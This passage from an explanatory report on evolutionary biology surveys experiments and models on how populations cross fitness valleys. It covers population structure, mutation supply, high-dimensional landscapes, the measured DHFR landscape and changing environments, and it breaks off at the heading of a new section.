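In *A Tortoise–Hare Pattern Seen in Adapting Structured and Unstructured Populations* (2015), Nahum, Godfrey-Smith and colleagues tested how population structure affects adaptation in *E. coli*. They divided the bacteria into many small cultures. Migrants could move only between nearby cultures in one treatment and between any cultures in the other. If the landscape has several peaks, restricted migration should slow the spread of the first good genotype and give distant cultures time to find better genotypes. If it has only one peak, restricted migration should just delay adaptation.

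The populations with restricted migration gained fitness more slowly at first but later overtook the others, and they accumulated more mutations. This is good evidence that the landscape was rugged and that restricting migration helped the bacteria explore it. But different cultures could have climbed different peaks from the same starting point without ever becoming less fit, so the result doesn't show directly that any culture went through a valley.

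An experiment in yeast had the opposite result. Kryazhimskiy, Rice and Desai (2012), in *Population Subdivision and Adaptation in Asexual Populations of Saccharomyces cerevisiae*, evolved 976 populations with several degrees of subdivision. More subdivided populations adapted more slowly, and even their luckiest groups did not, on average, find fitter genotypes than the well-mixed populations did. Spreading each good mutation quickly helped more than searching widely. The two experiments used different organisms in different environments, so their results need not conflict. Together they suggest that population structure helps only on some fitness landscapes. The yeast result also supports one part of the 1997 critique, the doubt that subdivision generally improves the response to selection.

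Another way to limit the search is to supply fewer mutations. Salverda, Koomen and colleagues (2017), in *Adaptive benefits from small mutation supplies in an antibiotic resistance enzyme*, made large and small libraries of mutants of TEM-1, the resistance enzyme from the earlier experiments, and selected them on an antibiotic that was new to it. With large libraries, resistance rose quickly as groups of mutations spread together, but progress later slowed and the lines converged on similar variants. With small libraries, the early improvements were smaller on average and more variable, but two lines reached exceptionally high resistance. Their variants shared three mutations with those from the large libraries and also had mutations of their own.

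The researchers then replayed parts of the evolution and examined the landscape around these variants. They attributed the two lines' success to chance and to avoiding the groups of mutations that led the large-library lines to local peaks. The experiment shows that faster early adaptation can lead to a worse outcome. But only two lines were outstanding, so it gives little reason to expect a small mutation supply to do better in any particular case.

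Healthcare in Europe's *Antibiotic resistance* describes an experiment in which researchers exposed 96 populations of *E. coli*, each with either 2 million or 200 million cells, to steadily increasing doses of cefotaxime. After 500 generations, the large populations had developed significantly stronger resistance than the small ones. In their paper on the experiment, *Population size mediates the contribution of high-rate and large-benefit mutations*, Schenk, Zwart and colleagues found that large and small populations had acquired similar numbers of mutations but different types.

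In *Clonal Interference and Mutation Bias in Small Bacterial Populations in Droplets*, populations with an effective size of about 27,000 were so small that a shortage of beneficial mutations limited their adaptation. Bacteria with a 30-fold higher mutation rate could use rarer mutations with larger benefits. A small population may avoid an inferior peak but may also lack the mutations it needs to climb any peak. In these two experiments with whole bacteria, the shortage of beneficial mutations mattered more, at least in the short term.

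### Variation that softens the valley

Genetically identical individuals often differ in how fast they reproduce, which can reduce the handicap of an intermediate. In *Fitness variation in isogenic populations leads to a novel evolutionary mechanism*, Van Egeren, Madsen and Michor (2018) simulated a population of 100 cells in which the intermediate had a 5% disadvantage. The harmful mutation was more likely to reach fixation when it arose in a cell that was doing unusually well for other reasons, and the cell's descendants inherited that advantage for long enough. With their standard settings, variation that lasted only 1 to 10 generations made no difference. Fluctuations in gene activity, which they say persist for three or four divisions in human cells, may therefore be too brief, but some chemical marks on DNA last for more than 20 divisions. In populations of thousands or more, tunnelling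 was faster than this route.

Some microbes also switch at random between two physical states without any change in their genes. Tadrowski, Evans and Waclaw (2018), in *Phenotypic Switching Can Speed up Microbial Evolution*, modelled a mutation that reduces growth by 40% in one state but has no effect in the other. A lineage can avoid the valley by switching to the second state, acquiring both mutations there and switching back. In a simulated population of at most about 100 cells, with a mutation probability of one in 100,000, the best switching rates shortened the average wait for the double mutant roughly a hundredfold. Very frequent switching lost this benefit because cells with only the first mutation kept returning to the state where it was harmful.

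Both results come from models, so they show that such variation could help, but not how often it does. In *Adaptive challenges*, a thesis on the mathematics of valley crossing, Osmond (2018) found that peak shifts become much easier when inheritance favours one variant over another. For example, some genes get into more than half of an individual's eggs or sperm. Cultural inheritance can have the same effect, because a trait that people readily copy can spread even if it reduces the number of children they have.

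## Whether landscapes with many dimensions have real traps

A population needs drift or tunnelling to cross a valley only if it has no way up from where it is. Fisher doubted that populations would often be stuck like this, because a genotype can change in so many directions. A DNA sequence of 100 letters has 300 neighbours, since each letter can change to any of three others, and the sequence is a peak only if all 300 are less fit.

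### Rare as a share, vast in number

The easiest case to calculate is a landscape in which each genotype has a random fitness, unrelated to the fitness of its neighbours. If a genotype has L sites and each site can hold any of a letters, the genotype has (a − 1)L neighbours. It is a peak if it is the fittest member of the group made up of itself and those neighbours. Every member has the same chance of being the fittest, so the probability that a genotype is a peak is

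1 / ((a − 1)L + 1)

With the four letters of DNA, this is 1 in 31 for a sequence of ten letters and 1 in 301 for a sequence of 100. Fisher was right in the sense that peaks become a smaller share of all genotypes as dimensions are added, but the number of genotypes grows much faster than the share falls. About 34,000 of the roughly one million ten-letter sequences would be peaks, compared with about 5 × 10^57 of the roughly 1.6 × 10^60 sequences of 100 letters.

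How much this matters depends on how high the peaks are. On a random landscape with L = 100, each peak is the best of 301 random values. If fitness values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average peak has a fitness of 301/302, and a population loses almost nothing by stopping there. If they follow a bell curve, the average peak is about 2.9 standard deviations above the mean, while the fittest sequence is about 16 above it. In simulations by Srivastava and colleagues, increasing the number of possible letters per site brought populations closer to the best genotype when fitness values were evenly spread, but left them further from it when the values followed a bell curve. Adding dimensions therefore doesn't reliably remove the problem, at least on random landscapes.

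### Neutral networks and ridges

Real landscapes are not random, partly because many mutations do not affect the organism. For example, an RNA molecule's shape affects what it can do, and a great many sequences fold into the same shape. A neutral network is a set of genotypes that produce the same form and are linked by single mutations. A population can drift through such a network without becoming less fit, and as it drifts, new forms come within one mutation of it.

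If all genotypes with the same form are equally fit, we can apply the formula for peaks to each neutral network as if it were a single point. Its neighbours are all the other forms that one mutation can produce from at least one sequence in the network. If there are 1,000 of these and each form has a random fitness, the network has a 1 in 1,001 chance of being a peak, even if no single sequence in it has more than 30 neighbours. Srivastava and colleagues add that, among networks that are peaks, those with more neighbouring forms are fitter on average.

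The evolutionary biologist Sergey Gavrilets argued that landscapes with very many dimensions have no separate peaks, because ridges of nearly equal fitness join the peaks together. *Predicting evolution and visualizing high-dimensional fitness landscapes* (Østman and Adami, 2013) explains that he offered this as a solution to the problem of crossing valleys.

More dimensions give each sequence more neighbours, which makes good sequences more likely to be connected. Suppose 1 in 100 sequences works well and these good sequences are scattered at random. If each sequence has 300 neighbours, a good one has three good neighbours on average. Each of those has good neighbours of its own, so chains of good sequences run across the landscape. If each sequence had only 27 neighbours, a good one would have 0.27 good neighbours on average, and most would be isolated. As a rough rule, long chains form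 once the average is above one. Gavrilets called a landscape with such chains holey, because it resembles level ground with holes in it.

The conclusion depends on good sequences being common enough. If only one in a million is as fit as the population's present sequence, even 300 neighbours are far too few to be likely to include one. Ridges should therefore be easier to find at moderate levels of fitness than near the top, where few genotypes are equally fit.

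Østman and Adami doubted that populations would use the ridges even if they exist. They simulated a population of 100 that could reach a target genotype by two paths. One path took two mutations, the first of which reduced fitness to 0.7. The other was a longer series of neutral mutations. Unless mutations were very rare, the population was more likely to take the shorter path, through the fitness valley. So a ridge may not be the usual way off a peak, but the peak is no more of a trap, since the population leaves it either way.

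They also used the NK model to test whether peaks disappear as dimensions are added. In this model, each of N genes contributes a random amount to fitness, which depends on its own variant and on those of K other genes. With K fixed at 8, the number of peaks grew exponentially as N rose from 21 to 30. High peaks also tended to lie close together, whereas Gavrilets's model has good genotypes throughout the landscape. But this is a weak test of the ridge argument. Because the contributions are random decimal numbers, neighbouring genotypes almost never have exactly equal fitness, and a ridge with tiny bumps would count as a series of peaks.

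Neutral networks can also hold a population back. In Biomorphs, a computer model of developing body shapes, Srivastava and colleagues report that 32% of simulated populations were still moving after a million steps, and the rest had stopped on local peaks. In RNA simulations, when two fitter shapes were within reach of a neutral network, populations sometimes settled on the less fit of the two because many more mutations led to it.

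### Detours and duplicated genes

Theorists call a detour through another gene, like the one C opened in the earlier example, an extra-dimensional bypass. Allowing more letters at each site also creates bypasses, but it adds routes to inferior peaks too. In one set of simulated landscapes that Srivastava and colleagues describe, more letters increased the number of uphill routes to the best peak but reduced their share of all uphill routes. They also warn that studies of proteins can overestimate the number of bypasses, because some amino acid changes require two or three changes in the DNA and so are not single steps.

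Bypasses also require the other genes to affect the interaction that causes the valley. If Ab and aB remain less fit than ab and AB whatever variants the other genes have, adding more genes will not create an uphill route from ab to AB. Such fixed valleys are common in the NK model when K, the number of other genes each gene interacts with, is small. If K stays constant as the number of genes grows, the chance that an uphill route connects two distant genotypes falls towards zero, even though these landscapes are much less rugged than random ones. This is probably the best theoretical objection to the claim that many dimensions are enough to remove traps. It also means that the number of peaks can be a poor guide to how easily a population can move across the landscape.

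So far, a step has meant replacing one letter or gene variant with another. Mutations can also copy, delete or move whole stretches of DNA, and a change of this kind may improve a genotype that no single-letter change can. For example, a duplication can create a spare copy of a gene, which can then change while the original keeps performing its function.

In *Innovation in viruses*, Banse, Elena and Beslon (2024) simulated this for virus-like genomes. They ran 900 populations of 4,096 individuals in a constant environment, starting from already well-adapted genomes. Most populations gained almost no fitness, but a few improved substantially in short bursts. Duplications started the strongest bursts, while valley crossings and movement along neutral ridges started some of the others.

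The researchers attribute this to the number of possible mutations of each kind. A genome of 1,000 letters, each with two possible values as in their simulations, has 1,000 possible single-letter changes. It has about a billion possible duplications, because the start and end of the copied stretch and the place of insertion can each vary. At their mutation rate, a population of that size would produce about 400 mutations of each kind per generation. It would produce all the single-letter changes in a few dozen generations, but would need more than two million generations to produce a billion duplications. A population may therefore appear stuck on a peak for a long time when it just hasn't produced the right duplication yet. The result comes from a simulation with a simplified genetic system, so it doesn't show how often real viruses improve this way.

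### A measured landscape with 514 peaks

In *A rugged yet easily navigable fitness landscape*, Papkou, Garcia-Pastor and colleagues (2023) tested whether ruggedness keeps populations from reaching high fitness. They worked with dihydrofolate reductase (DHFR), an enzyme that *E. coli* needs and that the antibiotic trimethoprim blocks. They edited the nine DNA letters that encode three neighbouring amino acids in the enzyme, which gives 4^9, or 262,144, possible variants. They then grew the bacteria with trimethoprim and estimated the fitness of 261,382 variants by comparing how common each one was before and afterwards.

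About 93% of the variants had an enzyme that did not work. The team set aside those with no working neighbour and analysed the largest remaining connected group, which had 135,178 variants. This group had 514 peaks, of which 408 were less fit than the normal *E. coli* gene. The team classed 74 as high peaks, which gave at least a hundred times the normal gene's resistance to trimethoprim.

In a million simulated climbs from random variants, 76.5% reached a high peak. Only 14% would have done so if populations were equally likely to stop at any peak. The researchers also simulated 2,600 populations with realistic sizes and mutation rates, in which several mutants could compete at once. Of these, 73.1% reached a high peak within 100,000 generations.

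Most individual routes were nevertheless blocked. From variants five mutations away from a high peak, 21% of the shortest routes led uphill at every step, not much more than the 15% (18 of 120) that Weinreich and colleagues found in TEM-1. From nine mutations away, only 1% did. But nine mutations can occur in 362,880 orders, so 1% is more than 3,000 routes. On average, a variant had about 1,200 shortest uphill routes to high peaks and only two to low ones.

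Long detours explain little of this. The shortest uphill route to a high peak averaged 6.65 mutations, compared with 6.06 if every direct route had been open. The chemistry of the enzyme seems to matter more. Nearly all working variants, and all the high peaks, have either aspartic acid or glutamic acid at position 27. These two amino acids are similar, and so are the DNA codes that specify them. Most of the simulated populations that reached a high peak first acquired one of these amino acids and then kept climbing.

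About a quarter of the simulated populations still ended on inferior peaks, and this depended mostly on where they started. When the team ran 1,000 climbs from each of 1,000 variants, 209 of the variants never led to a high peak, and these account for most of the failures. From the other variants, a population was very likely to reach some high peak, but chance largely determined which one. Climbs from the same variant ended on about 30 different high peaks on average.

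These simulations mainly test whether a population that starts at a random point gets stuck on a low peak. They are weaker evidence about whether a population already on a low peak can leave it, which rarely happened. The starting points were also unusual, since about 87% of the variants in the analysis had a non-working enzyme.

Two other studies had similar results. According to the review *How far can you go?*, D'Costa and colleagues found extensive epistasis in DHFR, but most starting sequences had an uphill route to the best one. Westmann, Goldbach and Wagner studied TetR, a bacterial protein that controls the activity of other genes, in *The highly rugged yet navigable regulatory landscape* (2024). They found many peaks, but the high ones were readily accessible. Wagner was also a senior member of the DHFR team, so the two results are not fully independent.

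### How far the DHFR result extends

In *On the Probability of Reaching High Peaks in Fitness Landscapes*, Li and Zhang (2025) asked whether DHFR is typical. They first repeated the analysis and got almost the same figure, 76.4%. When they included all 261,382 measured variants, the number of peaks rose from 514 to 4,055, and 69.1% of simulated populations reached the highest 14% of them. Many of the extra peaks may not be real. They lie among variants whose enzymes do not work, where small measurement errors could make one variant look slightly fitter than its neighbours.

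They then applied the same test to five other measured landscapes. Across all six, the share of populations that reached the highest 14% of peaks ranged from 32.4% to 96.9%. It was relatively low for a yeast RNA molecule and relatively high for part of the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus. Some of these landscapes record how brightly a protein glows or how tightly it binds to another molecule, which may not correspond closely to fitness. Even so, the range is wide enough to show that DHFR cannot represent landscapes in general. In every landscape, high peaks attracted a disproportionate share of populations, which gives some support to the view that evolution usually finds good solutions.

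Papkou and colleagues emphasised that high peaks have large adaptive basins, meaning that many genotypes have uphill routes to them. Li and Zhang found that higher peaks had larger basins in every landscape they examined, including those where populations often failed to reach high peaks. Populations can miss a peak with a large basin because basins overlap, so the same genotype can have routes to many peaks. Srivastava and colleagues cite a calculation by Oros and Krug (2026) for long DNA sequences with random fitness, in which the average peak has an uphill route from 52.8% of all genotypes. A sequence of 100 letters would have about 5 × 10^57 peaks, so knowing that a population has a route to one of them helps very little in predicting where it will end up. In Li and Zhang's simulations of random landscapes, only about 25% of populations reached the highest 14% of peaks.

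The ruggedness of the DHFR landscape is also debatable. With nine sites and four letters, the formula gives one peak for every 28 genotypes, or about 9,300 peaks among the measured variants if fitness were random. The landscape has 4,055, less than half that number. For the smaller landscape, Papkou and colleagues wrote that a random one would have about as many peaks as the 514 they found. Li and Zhang shuffled the fitness values and got an average of 1,487 peaks when they shuffled only the working variants and 5,913 when they shuffled all of them. They concluded that DHFR is easy to climb partly because it is smoother than it first appears. Simulated landscapes that combined an overall slope with random bumps, and had a similar share of peaks, were usually at least as easy to climb as DHFR.

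All of these landscapes are tiny samples. The DHFR experiment varied only three of the protein's 159 amino acids. Quanta Magazine's *Evolving Bacteria Can Evade Barriers to 'Peak' Fitness* quotes Papkou as saying that mapping every version of even one gene is impossible, and notes that a different temperature or drug dose would have produced a different landscape. Papkou and colleagues expected to find more uphill routes for a less essential gene, and fewer where amino acids depend more strongly on one another. The experiments show that a landscape can have hundreds of peaks and still let most populations reach a good one, but they can't yet show how often this is true in nature.

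### Uphill all the way, but too far

A population might also fail to reach the best genotype without ever getting stuck. Srivastava and colleagues describe work by Artem Kaznatcheev (2019) that draws on computational complexity, the study of how fast the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. He constructed landscapes with sign epistasis but no reciprocal sign epistasis, so each has only one peak. If a population always takes the most beneficial mutation available, the number of steps it needs to reach that peak grows faster than any fixed power of the number of genes. In one case with 120 genes, a population that took one step per second would need longer than the age of the universe (about 4 × 10^17 seconds).

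With two variants per gene, no genotype in that landscape is more than 120 mutations from the peak. The climb can be so long because, with sign epistasis, a population may acquire a mutation, reverse it after other genes have changed, and later acquire it again. The landscape has 2^120, or about 10^36, genotypes, more than enough for a long, indirect route.

These landscapes always contain a short uphill route to the peak. The genes at which the population differs from the peak form a smaller landscape, which also has just one peak because there is no reciprocal sign epistasis. At least one of those genes must therefore have a beneficial mutation that brings the population a step closer, and the same is true after every step. The population misses the short route because the mutation with the largest immediate benefit often leads elsewhere. Choosing at random among the beneficial mutations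 doesn't always solve the problem, since earlier work had found single-peaked landscapes on which that method is also too slow.

If a population is still climbing, it has no valley to cross, and we can't tell from the number of peaks how long the climb will take. Some of the poor designs described earlier could then result from unfinished climbs.

Nobody knows whether natural landscapes are like this, and Srivastava and colleagues caution that the models greatly simplify evolution. The extreme case is also hard to reconcile with how selection works. If fitness doubled over 4 × 10^17 steps, the average advantage per step would be about 2 × 10^−18. By Kimura's formula, a mutation with so small an advantage would behave like a neutral one in any real population. A milder version, in which a population keeps finding small improvements for a very long time, is easier to believe. The short climbs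 in DHFR, which averaged 5.6 mutations, are not strong evidence against it, because an experiment on nine DNA letters leaves little room for a long route.

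## When the environment changes: how a valley can become a slope

So far, this report has treated each genotype's fitness as fixed. In nature, fitness depends on changing conditions such as temperature, food, competitors and drugs. Biologists call a fitness landscape that changes over time a fitness seascape, a term Ville Mustonen and Michael Lässig used in the title of a 2009 article. Adaptation ends when a population reaches a peak on a fixed landscape, but on a seascape a genotype at a peak one year may be on a slope the next, and selection then moves the population again.

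A change of environment frees a population from its peak only if it reverses the fitness order of two neighbouring genotypes, so that a mutant that was less fit than the resident type becomes fitter. Many changes don't do this. For example, if a milder climate halved the disadvantage of every harmful mutation, the valleys would become shallower but wouldn't disappear.

### The two-gene example in warm and cold conditions

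Suppose the fitnesses in the earlier two-gene example are for warm conditions, and the bacteria sometimes live in the cold. The table gives each genotype's fitness relative to ab in the same conditions, so it doesn't show whether warm or cold conditions are harsher.

| Genotype | Fitness when warm | Fitness when cold |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Ab | 0.95 | 1.05 |
| aB | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| AB | 1.10 | 1.00 |

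In warm conditions, ab and AB are both peaks, as before, but in the cold Ab is the only peak. Once the weather turns cold, a population of ab bacteria is no longer stuck, because an Ab mutant is 5% fitter than the bacteria around it and can spread to the whole population.

When warmth returns, every bacterium is Ab, and either of two single mutations would raise its fitness from 0.95. Changing A back to a raises it to 1.00, while changing b to B raises it to 1.10. Suppose the two mutations are equally common and a mutant's chance of fixation is proportional to its advantage. B is then three times as likely to spread first, since its advantage is 0.15 rather than 0.05, so the population goes on to AB 75% of the time and back to ab 25% of the time. Kimura's formula gives 73% for AB because the chance of fixation rises slightly more slowly than the advantage.

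A spell of cold makes the crossing much faster. In constant warmth, a population of 10,000 in which each mutation occurs once in ten million births, the rate used in the earlier table of waiting times, would need about 2.5 billion generations on average to tunnel through the valley. In the cold, a new Ab mutant arises about once in 1,000 generations and has roughly a 10% chance of taking over, so the average wait for a successful one is about 10,000 generations. Once warmth returns, the population leaves Ab after about 2,700 generations on average, usually for AB.

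The 75% figure depends strongly on the mutation rates. If mutations from A to a were ten times as common as mutations from b to B, the population would reach AB only 23% of the time. A population of a billion bacteria is almost certain to reach AB when warmth returns. While it is settled on Ab in the cold, it includes about 2,000 ab and 2,000 AB bacteria at any moment, because mutation keeps producing them. Both types increase in the warmth, but AB increases faster and outcompetes ab.

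If the cold returns, however, Ab is again the fittest type, and selection removes B. If long warm and cold seasons alternated, the population would end about three-quarters of the warm seasons at AB and the rest at ab. It keeps AB permanently only if the cold never returns or another mutation lets AB compete with Ab in the cold.

Selection favoured the fitter type at every step. Ab spread because it beat ab in the cold, and AB spread because it beat Ab in the warmth. The population did become less fit when the weather warmed, but this was different from the descent into a valley that selection would normally prevent. As de Vos, Dawid and colleagues pointed out in *Breaking evolutionary constraint with a trade-off ratchet* (2015), a change of environment lowers the fitness of the whole population at once. Selection acts on differences between members, so it does not oppose a loss that they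 all share.

### A protein and the DNA it binds

De Vos and colleagues found this kind of escape in the system that *E. coli* uses to control its *lac* genes, which let it take in and digest the sugar lactose. Without lactose, making the products of these genes is wasteful, and a protein called the *lac* repressor largely shuts the genes down by binding to the operator, a short stretch of DNA beside them. Lactose weakens this binding, and the genes become active.

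The repressor has to fit the operator as a key fits a lock. Changing only one of them usually spoils the fit, but changing both can produce a new pair that fits better, so the system is a good place to look for reciprocal sign epistasis. Two amino acids in the repressor and four DNA letters in the operator largely determine the fit. The team named each variant after these amino acids and letters, so MK:acca has the amino acids M and K in the repressor and the letters acca in the operator.

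MK:acca works, but it represses the *lac* genes about 20 times less effectively than another variant, YQ:tggt. When the researchers combined the repressor of either variant with the operator of the other, repression was 100 to 200 times weaker than in YQ:tggt. Six mutations separate the two working pairs, which gives 64 combinations and 720 possible orders in which the mutations could occur. The team built the intermediates and measured each one in two environments, with and without IPTG, a chemical that acts on the repressor in place of lactose.

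The researchers assumed that fitness rises with gene activity when IPTG is present and with the strength of repression when IPTG is absent. None of the 720 orders led uphill all the way in either environment. Every order included a dip at least two mutations wide, in which performance fell by between threefold and about a hundredfold. Letting the population reverse earlier mutations did not open an uphill route either.

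When the environment could alternate, 21% of the orders became accessible. In one of them, the population starts without IPTG, and a single change in the operator (acca to tcca) improves repression. After that, no other mutation on the way to YQ:tggt helps. If IPTG appears, a change in the repressor (MK to MQ) and another in the operator (tcca to tgca) each make the genes more active, and the population stops at a new peak. The repressor now binds the DNA only weakly. This is a serious disadvantage once IPTG disappears, so mutations that restore the binding become beneficial, and they lead to YQ:tggt.

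These routes exist because mutations often have opposite effects on fitness in the two environments. Some repressor stays on the DNA even when IPTG is present, so a mutation that tightens the binding improves repression without IPTG but makes the genes less active with it. On the direct routes, 55% of the steps were beneficial in one environment and harmful in the other. The landscape had 3 peaks without IPTG and 13 with it, and no genotype was a peak in both. These trade-offs, which biologists usually regard as obstacles to adaptation, prevent a population in this system from getting stuck permanently.

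The researchers called the mechanism a ratchet, which is slightly misleading because a real ratchet turns only one way, whereas a change of environment can also favour mutations that lead back towards the starting point. They acknowledged this and concluded that these mutations make the mechanism less efficient but do not cancel its effect.

They also inferred the routes from measured genotypes rather than by evolving bacteria. When they calculated how quickly a population would get from MK:acca to YQ:tggt, they assumed it would stay there once it arrived. Since no genotype was a peak in both environments, further changes could displace a real population from YQ:tggt, just as the cold removes B in the two-gene example. The researchers noted this drawback. The study shows that alternation can open uphill routes across a valley that blocked all 720 direct orders, but not how often a real population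 would follow them.

An earlier paper from the same laboratory, *Environmental Dependence of Genetic Constraint* (de Vos, Poelwijk and colleagues, 2013), reconstructed the steps of a different change in this system, from the normal repressor to three variants that respond to IPTG in the opposite way. Selection could take some of the essential steps in one environment but not in another. The researchers traced this to the mutations' combined effects on the protein's stability and on how its shape responds to IPTG.

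### Selecting for weak resistance first

Experimenters have also used changing selection to evolve better variants. In *Environmental changes bridge evolutionary valleys*, Steinberg and Ostermeier (2016) compared four strategies for evolving the gene for TEM-15, a relative of the resistance enzyme TEM-1. The strategies differed in how selection changed along the way. The one that selected first for low antibiotic resistance and later for high resistance produced better variants than the other three. According to the review *Have you tried turning it off and on again?*, this strategy increased resistance four times as much as selection for high resistance alone.

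Steinberg and Ostermeier then examined the possible routes to one of the best variants and found that they depended on a mutation that was harmful at first. Combined with several neutral or only slightly helpful mutations, it raised resistance by more than would be expected from their separate effects. Under constant selection for high resistance, bacteria with the harmful mutation would tend to die out before they acquired the other mutations. Selection for low resistance makes the mutation advantageous, so it can become common.

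Selecting for low resistance in effect turns the landscape upside down, so a population can always leave a peak, because any mutation that lowers resistance is now an improvement. But the reversed selection does not favor routes that lead to a better peak. The strategy relies on there being many routes down, some of which end at the foot of a better peak. A mutation that destroyed the enzyme would also lower resistance, so the method can work only if the experimenter stops before the gene becomes useless.

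The experiment is therefore direct evidence that temporarily reversing selection can lead to a better final result. It is weaker evidence about nature, where no experimenter controls the timing of the reversal. The closest natural equivalent might be a period without antibiotics in which making the enzyme is a burden.

Bacteria in hospitals are more likely to meet a succession of different drugs. This may explain how they evolved TEM-50, the variant with no uphill route from TEM-1 under any one of 15 antibiotics. *Designing Antibiotic Cycling Strategies by Determining and Understanding Local Adaptive Landscapes* considered all 15 landscapes together and found 5,589 routes.

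This is an impressive change from zero, but the test is easy to pass. If each drug had an independent 50% chance of making a mutation helpful, only about one mutation in 33,000 would help under none of the 15. The real odds are less extreme because a mutation often has similar effects under related drugs. Still, the count mainly shows that bacteria could have reached TEM-50 one helpful mutation at a time if they met suitable drugs in a suitable order, not that they did.

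### A penalty that led to better programs

Researchers can trace every mutation in a population of digital organisms, which is difficult to do in a living one. Digital organisms are computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski (2015) used these programs in *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* to study what happens when one ability reduces fitness while another increases it.

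The programs could earn extra processing time by performing logical operations on strings of ones and zeros. AND gives a 1 wherever both strings have a 1, and EQU gives a 1 wherever the two strings match. All the populations came from one ancestor, in which the instructions needed for AND were also needed for EQU, so most ways of losing AND would also damage EQU. The researchers started 100 populations of 3,600 programs in an environment that rewarded EQU and ignored AND, and another 100 in an environment that rewarded EQU and took processing time away for AND.

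The most common programs in the populations that faced the penalty performed EQU about 343 times per life cycle on average, compared with 261 in the other group. The researchers then moved these programs to the environment without the penalty, where they were significantly fitter than the programs that had evolved there. The environment that rewarded only EQU had evidently kept many populations from finding the best ways to perform it.

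To find out why, the researchers examined the mutations that had eliminated AND. Of the 100 populations that faced the penalty, 47 lost the function, compared with only one of the others. The researchers could measure the mutations in 46 of the 47 cases, and all 46 were beneficial where they arose. When tested without the penalty, 32 were harmful, 9 were neutral and 5 were beneficial. So for most of these populations, the penalty had turned a downhill step into an uphill one. Ostrowski and her colleagues credit the idea to Wright, who called it "mass selection under changing conditions". Wright is better known for the shifting balance, but he also recognised this way off a peak, which needs no drift.

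The penalty did not remove the valley completely. In 27 of the 46 cases, two mutations occurred in the same copying event, almost 12 times as often as chance would predict. This suggests that even then, each mutation alone was often no improvement, which helps explain why 53 populations kept AND despite the penalty. Few mutations were suitable, since 44 of the 46 losses involved changes at one or two of the same four sites. The researchers recognised that some of the benefit may therefore have come from steering populations towards rare routes that were open in both environments.

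The benefit also depended on which function the researchers punished, even within this single digital world. When they instead punished a different operation, OR, in 100 populations from each of two ancestors, all 200 populations lost it, compared with 5 of another 200 that evolved without the penalty. But performance of EQU did not improve significantly in the descendants of either ancestor.

A theoretical study suggests that such cases need not be rare. *A model for the interplay between plastic tradeoffs and evolution* (Tikhonov, Kachru and Fisher, 2020) lets the strength of trade-offs evolve along with the organism. In this model, the best adaptations to one environment may commonly evolve in another. Populations with equal fitness can also differ in how they evolve next, because earlier environments shaped their trade-offs.

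### A test on 105 pairs of landscapes

Each of the experiments above used one system and a few environments, so they can't show how often change helps. To address this, Petak, Frati and colleagues (2025), in *The variability of evolvability*, simulated evolution on 105 pairs of landscapes. Each population had 1,000 individuals, and each individual was a ring of 22 cells whose cells all had the same gene network. The activity of one gene across the ring formed a two-dimensional pattern, with one row for each stage of development. An individual's fitness depended on how closely this pattern matched a target, with 1 for a perfect match.

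The targets came from cellular automata, simple programs that repeatedly update a row of cells that are either on or off. A cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours. A rule gives the next state for each of the eight possible combinations of these three states, so there are 2^8, or 256, rules. The researchers chose 15 that produced complex patterns. Both targets in a pair followed the same rule but began from different rows of cells, and an individual's development began from the same row as the current target.

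Some populations evolved towards one target for 10,000 generations, while others alternated between the two targets every 300 generations. The researchers compared the highest individual fitness and the highest average fitness that each population reached at any point in the run, so the temporary drop after each switch did not count against the alternating populations.

Switching had no consistent effect on the highest individual fitness. It raised it for some pairs and lowered it for others, and the direction depended strongly on the rule. One of the two overall statistical tests came close to the usual threshold for significance, but the other did not. In further simulations where the two targets followed different rules and individuals received no signal of the change, switching slightly reduced the highest fitness overall.

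Average fitness, by contrast, was generally higher with switching in both sets of simulations, probably because switching led populations to wider peaks, where most mutations do little damage. Suppose the best fitness on each of two peaks is 0.90, and half of each population has that fitness while the other half carries a new mutation. If the mutants have a fitness of 0.50 on the narrow peak and 0.85 on the wide one, the average is 0.70 on the narrow peak and 0.875 on the wide one. The researchers also found that mutations changed networks from switching populations less, which supports this explanation.

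A population that settles on a narrow peak for one target will probably drift or climb off it while the other target is in force. A population on a wide peak is more likely to still be on or near it when the first target returns. Repeated switching would therefore favour wide peaks, which may not be the highest. The populations with switching targets also moved further from their starting genotypes than those with a fixed target, even when switching reduced the highest fitness, so leaving a peak evidently does not guarantee finding a better one.

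### Why the outcome depended on where populations left off

If switching helps only by moving populations off the peaks where they are stuck, random disturbance should help in the same cases. Petak and colleagues tested this on 15 landscapes. Whenever the target would have switched, they either gave every individual a burst of extra mutations or selected for a random pattern for three generations. Fitness fell sharply after each burst, but in 13 of the 15 landscapes, both the highest and the average fitness eventually rose more than in undisturbed populations. Selecting for a random pattern gave very similar results.

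Random disturbance therefore helped more reliably than switching. The landscapes that gained most from disturbance were not the ones that gained most from switching, so the second target must do more than move populations off a peak. It also moves them toward a particular part of the landscape, which can be a good or bad starting point for evolving toward the original target.

Rules 54 and 122 show the contrast. Just before the first switch, the researchers took the fittest network, made many mutated copies of it and scored them against the next target. With rule 54, many of the copies had high fitness on the new target. The population was already on a slope, and selection could improve it quickly. With rule 122, the population had found the best possible solution to its current target, but that solution was on a wide, low plateau in the new landscape. Almost every mutation left its fitness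 there unchanged, so selection had almost no differences in fitness to act on. The population would have done better on the new target starting from a random network.

Among the pairs the researchers examined closely, switching helped more when the mutated copies varied more in fitness on the coming target. This variation accounted for about half of the differences between pairs in how much switching helped, once the researchers excluded two rules as outliers. The result fits the comparison of rules 54 and 122, but it rests on 13 pairs, and the researchers tried several predictors of which only this one worked, so it needs testing on new landscapes.

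With rules 50 and 70, the two outliers, populations evolved networks that used the starting row to produce the correct pattern for either target, so they no longer needed new mutations after a switch. Some of these networks also produced the right pattern from new starting rows. With rules 54 and 30, populations became better at switching by mutation. They evolved networks that a few mutations could convert from one pattern to the other, and the share of offspring that improved after each switch grew over time.

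Evolvability is a population's capacity to produce useful new variation, and it can increase in more than one way at once. Petak and colleagues cite Kumawat and colleagues' *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change* (2025), in which changing environments raised both mutation rates and the share of mutations that were useful. Neither change guarantees that a population will find a higher peak, since it can instead become very quick at moving between two mediocre solutions.

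These results come from artificial targets and one method of selection, in which the best 100 individuals left equal numbers of offspring and the other 900 left none. The researchers caution that other methods might give different results. But the study is good evidence against a general rule that changing environments help populations reach higher peaks. Testing only a few of the 105 pairs could have shown either a strong benefit or a strong harm, depending on which pairs were chosen.

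### How often the environment changes

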